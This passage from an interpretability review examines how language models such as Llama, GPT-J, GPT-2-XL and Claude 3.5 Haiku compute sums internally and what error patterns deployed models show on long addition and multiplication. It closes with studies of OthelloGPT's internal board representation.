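The researchers matched 91 percent of the top neurons to at least one rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose. If a rule covered 1,000 prompts, at least 600 of the neuron's 1,000 strongest prompts had to fit it. They also wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a network this way. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids part of this problem by defining its candidate heuristics, along with the correct rule, from the task. It then tests which of them best predicts a model's behaviour.

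### Removing the rules

A neuron can match a rule without the model relying on it, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two knockout experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons that matched one rule, then tested the model on prompts that fit the rule and prompts that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, generally more than on the others.

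The drop was not larger for two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on many prompts that fit their rule, so removing them changes nothing there. Several kinds of rule also support each answer. In the simplified example, removing the range rule leaves 158 tied with 188, but another neuron that boosts results between 140 and 170 would keep 158 ahead.

The second experiment removed this backup. For each prompt, the researchers listed all the rules that its numbers and answer satisfied, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This is the stronger evidence, because the researchers used the numbers in the prompt to predict which neurons would matter.

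Neither experiment tests whether the rules operate without a fixed order. An ordered procedure that depended on these neurons would break down too.

### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B is less accurate on multiplication, at 84 percent, than on addition. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for its errors. Too few neurons might have rules that fit the prompt, or the neurons might add too little to the right answer's logit. They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was lower on those prompts, which supports the second explanation, although both the difference and the sample were small.

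*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found further evidence for it by giving Llama models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code. Llama3-8B got 97 percent of multiplications right in code, but 75 percent as bare sums and 65 percent as word problems. The researchers identified neurons that were important in all three formats. For calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

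Copying the activations of only the neurons that ranked in the top 50 of their layer in every format repaired more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. The neurons needed for the right answer were therefore present in the failed runs, but had the wrong activations.

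The experiment doesn't show where the error began. Many of these neurons favour particular answers directly, so copying their activations also copies much of the answer. The error could have started in earlier layers, for instance in how the model processes the wording of the problem. The neurons also may not follow the same rules in every format, since on average only 31 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats.

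### How the rules develop

Nikankin and colleagues examined released copies of Pythia saved every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would still follow the same rules at the end of training accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total contribution of all rule-following neurons. At every stage, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

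This differs from the small modular-addition network, which memorized its training questions before a general method took over. Pythia may still have had an earlier mechanism, because the copy from step 23,000 was the first of these to do arithmetic well. Even the final model is a weak example of successful arithmetic, since it answered only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions correctly in the range the researchers used.

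### Fast and slow waves

Other researchers have found more regularity in how language models add. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7 percent of new sums right. When they applied the logit lens between layers 20 and 30, the predictions were usually wrong but often within ten of the answer. The model seemed to estimate the sum and then refine it.

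A Fourier analysis of each layer's contribution to the logits explained this. Slow waves, which rise and fall over hundreds of numbers, favoured all numbers near the answer, 108. A slow wave alone is too flat to pick out the answer. If a wave with a period of 520 gives 108 a score of 1, it gives 107 a score of 0.9999. Fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The wave with period 2 favoured even numbers and the one with period 5 favoured numbers ending in 3 or 8, so together they favoured numbers ending in 8.

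The researchers tested this by filtering the waves out of different parts of the network. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, answers tended to have the right last digit but be off by 10, 50 or 100. Answers were off by less than six when the fast waves in attention were missing instead.

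The waves came from the model's original training on text. When the researchers trained the same architecture from random weights on the sums alone, it developed no fast waves and reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached only 54 percent. But when the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a pre-trained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100 percent in all five runs. Training on text therefore gave the model a useful encoding of numbers that it did not learn from the sums alone.

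### Adding on a helix

The filtering results come from a model with extra training on addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which had no such training. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent.

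They proposed that the residual stream at a number's position encodes the number a as

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. With one value of T this describes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase: as a increases, the point moves steadily upwards while turning around a circle, and completes a turn every T steps. With four values it has one direction for size and four circles, so nine quantities in total. Turning each circle by the second number's angle adds the numbers:

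| Circle | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | The last two digits are 85 |
| T = 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, the same as 180° | The last digit is 5 |
| T = 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, the same as 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| T = 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |

This is the Clock algorithm from modular addition, with periods suited to decimal numbers. It needs no separate step for the carry. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the process into four stages:

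1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

A good fit would show only that a helix can describe the activations, so the researchers also patched the fitted helix into the model. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activation at that number's position with the helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual activation and 3.09 for a nine-part polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Erasing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as erasing the whole activation.

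The circles seem to make addition more accurate. GPT-J's activations also represent a number's size along an almost straight line, so the model could in principle add by combining distances along that line. When the researchers simulated this method, it got fewer than 20 percent of sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 percent right. Small deviations from the line were enough to put the answer off by one or more.

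The helix also explains why GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by ten. Of all its wrong answers, 46 percent are ten too low and 28 percent are ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage, where the logits repeat with a period of ten. If missed carries caused the answers that were ten too low, the last digits in those sums would nearly always add up to ten or more, but they did so no more often than in other errors.

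We can see why by scoring each candidate answer on how closely it matches the right one on the four circles. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 4. An answer off by one scores 1.12, but an answer off by ten scores 3.81 because it differs only on the largest circle. The errors are more often too low because the logits are generally biased towards smaller numbers.

The main gap in the account is the third stage, where the researchers found components that receive the helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The helix for a + b also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. For three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less of GPT-J's behaviour than a general statistical summary of the same size,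 so the model's encoding of numbers probably contains more than a helix.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers began from neither single neurons nor waves when they traced 36 + 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the method. They trained a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLP layers, made of 30 million features, which are artificial neurons that more often correspond to recognisable patterns. They then traced which features influenced the answer and tested the results by changing those features in the original model. The two parallel paths that they found each have an intermediate step:

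| | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the inputs | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combined feature | "Near 36" plus "near 60" | "Ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" |
| Property of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The combined features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because a simple neuron can't detect only one particular sum, such as 5, directly from two separate numbers. Suppose a neuron adds one input from each number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs in different pairs, so together they come to the same positive amount. At least one of them must be positive, so the neuron is also active for a sum of 4 or 6.

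Suppressing features in the model confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place, while the size path stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

The model uses the same table entry in text where no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction for the year changed to 1998. In astronomical tables, the same feature helped predict when a measurement would end. The model has therefore learned a reusable piece of arithmetic, but it must also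 infer from the context what to add.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their replacement model only imperfectly reproduces the original.

### Asking the model how it added

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained this sum, it described carrying the 1 instead of these two paths. The explanation is correct as arithmetic, so checking it for mistakes would not reveal the mismatch. It also provides almost no evidence about which method the model used. The model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them, so it could have given the same explanation if its circuit had done long addition or if it had memorized the answer.

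One mismatch on one sum means that a plausible explanation needs an independent test, such as tracing or patching, but it doesn't show that models' explanations are always wrong. When a model instead writes out its working before the answer, the answer can depend on the written steps, so researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes.

### One mechanism or several?

The three accounts overlap. The response of a neuron that detects results ending in 8 repeats every ten numbers, and the response of a neuron for results between 150 and 180 resembles the crest of a slow wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J as sums of waves. A neuron then cuts off the lower part of its input, which can leave bands and stripes like those that Nikankin and colleagues classified as rules. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble the slow and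 fast waves in GPT-2-XL. The helix describes how a model encodes numbers, and the rules describe what single neurons do with them, so both can be true of the same network.

The studies still disagree about how much of the mechanism waves explain and what attention does. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of the mechanism, because models also use other kinds of rule. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports them, since some of its important features respond to sums that start with a particular digit, which waves describe poorly. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention does much of the computation for the last digit, but in Llama3-8B and GPT-J it mainly moves information to the MLP layers.

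The bag-of-heuristics account describes separate contributions that add up in any order, but some steps seem to depend on earlier ones. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 needs information about the result, and a simple neuron can't get this directly from the two inputs, so an earlier component has to combine them. This suggests that the calculation has at least two stages, at least in GPT-J and Pythia: one that combines the numbers and one that turns the result into logits. The account fits the second stage better than the whole calculation. Neurons in the Llama models instead multiply two weighted sums, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this difference is also why the helix for a + b fits Llama3.1-8B less well.

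A model can follow an orderly procedure and still give wrong answers. The evidence for the Clock is most detailed in GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, compared with 2 percent for Llama3.1-8B. By this report's definitions, GPT-J's procedure is partial because it lacks precision, even if it includes every step of the Clock.

The studies also used different numbers and prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and bare prompts, on which GPT-J got only 23 percent of additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added an instruction to output only a number. They also found an abrupt change in GPT-J's encoding at 100, so its method for two-digit numbers may not extend to larger ones. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still lack a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

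### Longer numbers and newer models

Most of these experiments concern older models that produce a short answer in a single pass, without writing out any steps. They also rely on models that treat each number as one token, which still affects which models researchers choose. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limited its arithmetic experiments to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partly because Qwen2.5-7B splits most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

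Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found signs of digit-by-digit processing in language models. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another sum. When they copied the ones-column activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer changed to 573. In Llama3-8B's additions, this kind of copying changed only the intended digit in 51 percent of cases for the ones, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. They found similar groups of neurons in Gemma 2 9B, which, unlike Llama3-8B, reads every digit as a separate token.

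These patches worked much less often in Llama3-70B, and the main experiments used only sums without carries. The columns in such sums are independent, so the results can't show how a model passes a carry from one column to the next. The groups were also large. On average, they together included about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

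Carries are central in Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, who studied Qwen3-4B, a newer model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. To find the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, for example, we can add the other columns and scale them by their place:

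14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the correct answer, 651. In the model's last layer, activations shifted smoothly as the unrounded carry increased. A small error in the estimate would matter most near a whole number, because 0.99 rounds down to 0 and 1.01 rounds down to 1.

The proposed mechanism resembles the approximate size estimates in the other models more than it resembles long addition, where each carry is exact. Much of the evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the activations. These show that the last layer contains information about the carry, but they don't establish how earlier layers compute it or whether the model rounds it in the proposed way.

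## Arithmetic mistakes of deployed language models

Companies do not publish the weights of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so outside researchers can't ablate their neurons or patch their activations. They can still give such a model thousands of sums and study its wrong answers, because different procedures produce different errors. For example, the correct answer to 4,712 + 3,591 is 8,303. Long addition that loses the carry out of the tens column gives 8,203, while placing the first number one column too far to the left gives 47,120 + 3,591 = 50,711. A rough estimate of the size combined with an exact last digit could give 8,293, with the two middle digits wrong. One wrong answer is weak evidence, but thousands of them can show which kind of mistake is common.

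### One hundred sums at every length

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on addition. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked a response as correct if any number in it was the right sum. None of the other prompts they tried gave much better results.

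As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model that didn't use a code tool. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake were especially common.

In a misalignment error, the model's answer matches the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, here 567900, for any shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 percent of the time.

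A close carry error is a missed carry from a column that adds up to 10 or an extra carry from a column that adds up to 9, counting any carry into the column. Such columns only just produce a carry or only just fail to. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column is 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so an answer of 302 has missed a close carry. In 10 + 19 = 29, the ones column is 9, so an answer of 39 has an extra carry. The error has to be the first wrong digit from the left. A random wrong digit there would fit the definition only about 2 percent of the time, because about a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10 and only one of the nine possible wrong digits then fits.

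| Model | Share of errors that are misalignment or close carry | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, which were at least 50 percent longer than the correct answer and sometimes had thousands of digits.

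### Three digits at a time

GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The number 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 in the first number and 4,560 in the second, so a model has to work out each token's place value from the length of the whole number. If the length is divisible by three, every token has three digits. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate at these lengths, particularly for long numbers.

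The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three. The Gemini and Gemma models, which process one digit per token, did not show this pattern. Bie and colleagues inferred the token sizes for Claude and Gemini from the companies' token-counting tools. The typical shift was three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place in the Gemini and Gemma models, or one full token in both groups. We would expect this if a model matches tokens by position and sometimes uses a neighbouring one.

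But models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so long tokens are not the main cause. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may even help, and that mixing token lengths reduces the benefit. Their evidence is correlational, but they cite an experiment by Singh and Strouse (2024) that changed the tokens directly. GPT-4 became more accurate when separators made it group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567.

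### A small chance of error at every close carry

A model that adds 75-digit numbers badly might have a procedure that stops working at some length. Bie and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, in which the model has the same small chance p of a mistake at every close carry, whatever happened at the others. With n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model misses 5 percent of close carries. A five-digit sum has about one close carry, so the model gets about 95 percent of such sums right. A 75-digit sum has about 15, so the same procedure gets only about 46 percent right (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). To get 99 percent of the 75-digit sums right, the model would have to miss fewer than one close carry in 1,400.

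The formula also predicts where the first mistake falls. The chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, chose p to match each model's overall error rate, and compared the predicted positions with the actual ones. The predictions were often accurate, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry. Models therefore make more of these errors on long numbers mainly because an imprecise step has more chances to fail.

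### Why borderline carries are hard

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to predict each carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. For the first digit of 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. That column produces a carry whether or not the ones column does, so the first digit must be 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones column, and a model that ignores that column has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

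They calculate that this rule gets the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, since it has to guess for only one of the 19 possible sums of two digits:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

This is close to the accuracy of two small open models, Gemma-7B (97.1 percent) and Mistral-7B (94.6 percent). But the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule should reach only 95 percent. Gemma-7B exceeded that, so it probably has some information about the ones column.

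Sums chosen to test the rule provide stronger evidence. Both models did well on the first digit when one column of lookahead was enough. They did much worse when the tens digits added up to 9, whether the ones column produced a carry (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142). Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time, showed the same weakness on six-digit numbers. The rule also predicts that adding more numbers is harder, because the carry can take more values, and accuracy fell about as fast as predicted. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which may look further ahead.

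The rounding mechanism that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B explains the same kind of mistake without assuming a limit on lookahead. If random noise disturbs the model's estimate of the carry before the model rounds it down, mistakes should cluster where the estimate is close to a whole number. This pattern explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate, with a fitted noise standard deviation of about 0.05. Wen and colleagues also built a correction step that reads the column sum and the carry from the model's activations, and it got 86.7 percent of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0 percent when they substituted the true carry, but only to 90.5 percent when they substituted the true column sum, so the carry reading was the main source of error.

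The two accounts predict different mistakes on individual sums. To illustrate this, the table applies Wen and colleagues' noise level to three-digit sums, although they fitted it to sums of three ten-digit numbers.

| Sum | Unrounded carry into the hundreds | Predicted errors, one-digit lookahead | Predicted errors, noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
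| 351 + 240 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 340 + 260 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

The last three sums all contain a close carry as Bie and colleagues define it, so their count of close carry errors can't distinguish between the two accounts, or between either account and real long addition with an unreliable carry. Long addition starts from the right and stores every carry exactly, which neither account requires. A model that makes the mistakes of faulty long addition may therefore not be doing long addition. The circuits that researchers have traced for short sums look quite different from long addition. Finer tests, such as comparing 351 + 240 with 340 + 260, could rule out some candidates, but they couldn't separate procedures that give the same wrong answers.

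### Mistakes in multiplication

Multiplication is harder for the same models. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measure a multiplication problem's difficulty as its total number of digits times its number of nonzero digits. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. With problems typed as numerals, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50 percent at a difficulty of about 53, GPT-5.4's at 69 and Grok 4.20's at 70. Presenting the same problems as images often lowered accuracy, but the models read the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

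Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, examined the wrong digits in models' answers, using 16,991 products and five small open models. The noisy-carry account fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a constant error rate did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7 percent of the time. Chance would give 44.4 percent, because four of the nine wrong digits share the right digit's parity. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, as a wrong carry would cause.

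One possible explanation is that the model represents whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, and more reliably. This would fit the fast waves that other researchers found in GPT-2-XL, one of which separates even numbers from odd ones. But Bolton and colleagues did not examine the model's activations. The effect was also much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B, yet only 69.5 percent of its errors had the right parity.

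### Code, written working and newer models

Letting a model run code prevents most of these mistakes, though it doesn't repair the model's own procedure for adding. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and it was the only system in Bie and colleagues' tests whose accuracy did not drop significantly with length. It still failed when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

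Writing out the steps has a less predictable effect on accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave five open models the same sums under three conditions: answer directly, work step by step, or follow a supplied version of long addition and record every step. They turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning mode. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26 percent right directly, 14 percent step by step and 39 percent with the supplied method. For the other models, the supplied method almost never beat both other conditions.

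Even when the rule helped, Qwen3-32B mostly did not follow it. It got 90 of 100 five-digit addition problems right, but recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded every digit of the result as 0, and its last recorded step would give 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460. A correct answer after written steps is therefore weak evidence that the model used those steps.

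Models trained to reason at length do much better. In Balter and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, the load of two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models. This written reasoning probably helped, but the models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

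In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on multiplication problems of up to nine digits by nine. No model in the May 2025 version had solved the nine-digit problem. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, but the model made no mistakes at this size in Balter and colleagues' tests. Results therefore also depend on how the test is run.

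Large models have improved greatly at multiplication since 2025. These tests do not show whether the models improved because they have a better internal procedure or because they write out more steps. The tests also do not repeat Bie and colleagues' experiment on the models of late 2026, so they do not show whether those models still misalign numbers or miss close carries when they answer long sums directly.

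### Weak sums and strong mathematics

Models of the same period solve research problems in mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes ten major problems that OpenAI solved in August 2026, including one in Ramsey theory that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. A month later, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields medalists state that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

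A weak procedure for addition is poor evidence about a language model's general mathematical ability. A person who couldn't reliably add two long numbers would be unlikely to prove new theorems, because people learn to add first, but language models don't have to learn these skills in that order. For the same reason, a model that proves theorems may still add badly when it has to answer immediately.

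If a model has a chance p of making an error at each step and never corrects its mistakes, the probability that it completes n steps without error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This applies to a sum that a model writes once from left to right, where a wrong digit stays wrong. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula in 2023 to argue that language models must fail at long outputs of any kind. By this formula, a 200-step proof with a 5 percent chance of error per step would succeed about once in 28,000 attempts, but in a long proof a model can check earlier steps, discard a failed approach and start again.

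## Internal models of boards and maps

The legal moves in a board game depend on the board, and the possible turns on a drive depend on the street map, but a list of moves or turns does not show the board or the map. A network that continues such lists correctly may have built an internal model of the board or map, or it may rely on patterns in the lists themselves. If it has such a model, the network may update it with a few general rules or with many special ones.

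Researchers have studied this most closely with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

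Each square has a letter for its row and a number for its column. If black opens a game of Othello with C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, and white can then play C4, C6 or E6. The record of the game so far is just "C5", so a network has to compute the flipped disc and white's legal moves from that.

### Reading and changing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello. Because the moves were random legal ones, the task required no strategy or looking ahead. The network received no rules or board, only 60 tokens for the squares that players can fill. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that open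 with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

The researchers then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes misread at least 20 percent of squares, but small neural networks used as probes misread as few as 1.7 percent. To find out whether OthelloGPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

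Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board accurately if discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, compared with only 75 percent for linear probes using the labels "black" and "white". A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, and a linear probe can't easily express this switch. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method.

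These interventions are good evidence that OthelloGPT uses its internal board. They don't show how it computes the board, because the researchers overwrite the result of that computation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer Othello network, which can't replay a game move by move.

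The internal board also does not account for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues used the logit lens to find the earliest layer with the right legal moves, and their probes to find the earliest layer with a fully correct board. From about the middle of the game, the right legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. A simpler rule may be enough at that stage, since most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves. But changing the internal board still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

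### Rules for particular squares

OthelloGPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It finishes computing the board after one move in its late layers, and the early layers at the next move can't use the result.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network instead combines many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. They describe one of these rules in detail:

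If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

Here "yours" means the discs belong to the player who just played A4, since the other player moves next. The rule is a reasonable guess because A4 is on the edge of the board, and a disc there often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4.

The researchers traced the rule to a neuron in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7) that pushes the three squares towards "yours". A neuron in layer 0 suppresses the layer 1 neuron if B4 is empty, and three attention heads supply information about whether anyone has played B4. The rule checks whether the squares are occupied but not who owns the discs. For example, the neuron can mark the discs on B4 and C4 as captured when they still belong to the other player because no disc further along the line closes the trap. When the rule was wrong, the internal board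 took longer to become correct, but later layers repaired it. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

Lin and colleagues found similarly specialized neurons in the step from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty C4 followed by an opponent's disc on D4 and the player's own disc on E4. For 75 percent of them, a neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected the pattern, or a group of patterns that allow the same move, almost without error. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percent on average and barely affected other moves. We would expect such a small effect if many neurons support the same move. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer instead raised the probability of the move by 15 percent.

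One reader objected in the comments that any fast parallel algorithm would look like this. A program that checks every square at once consists of local checks, and it may contain false branches that other parts suppress. The checks would still form a single algorithm if a short description generated them all, just as one generates the 200 small rules of long addition. To answer this fair objection, researchers would have to compare the rules for different squares and see whether they are copies of one pattern. Finding more local rules would not be enough. The original researchers say they can't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

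### Extracting the rules automatically

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, to search for such rules in every MLP layer. They fitted a tree to predict each neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each path through a tree has at most four questions, so people can read it as a rule, such as "C4 is empty and D4 is yours and E4 is mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent).

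To test the rules, the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they instead set the same neurons to their average activity, accuracy fell sharply. For each square, they also chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared the network's predictions on positions containing only that pattern with its predictions on positions containing only the other.

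| Effect on the move, for the 48 squares away from the centre | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
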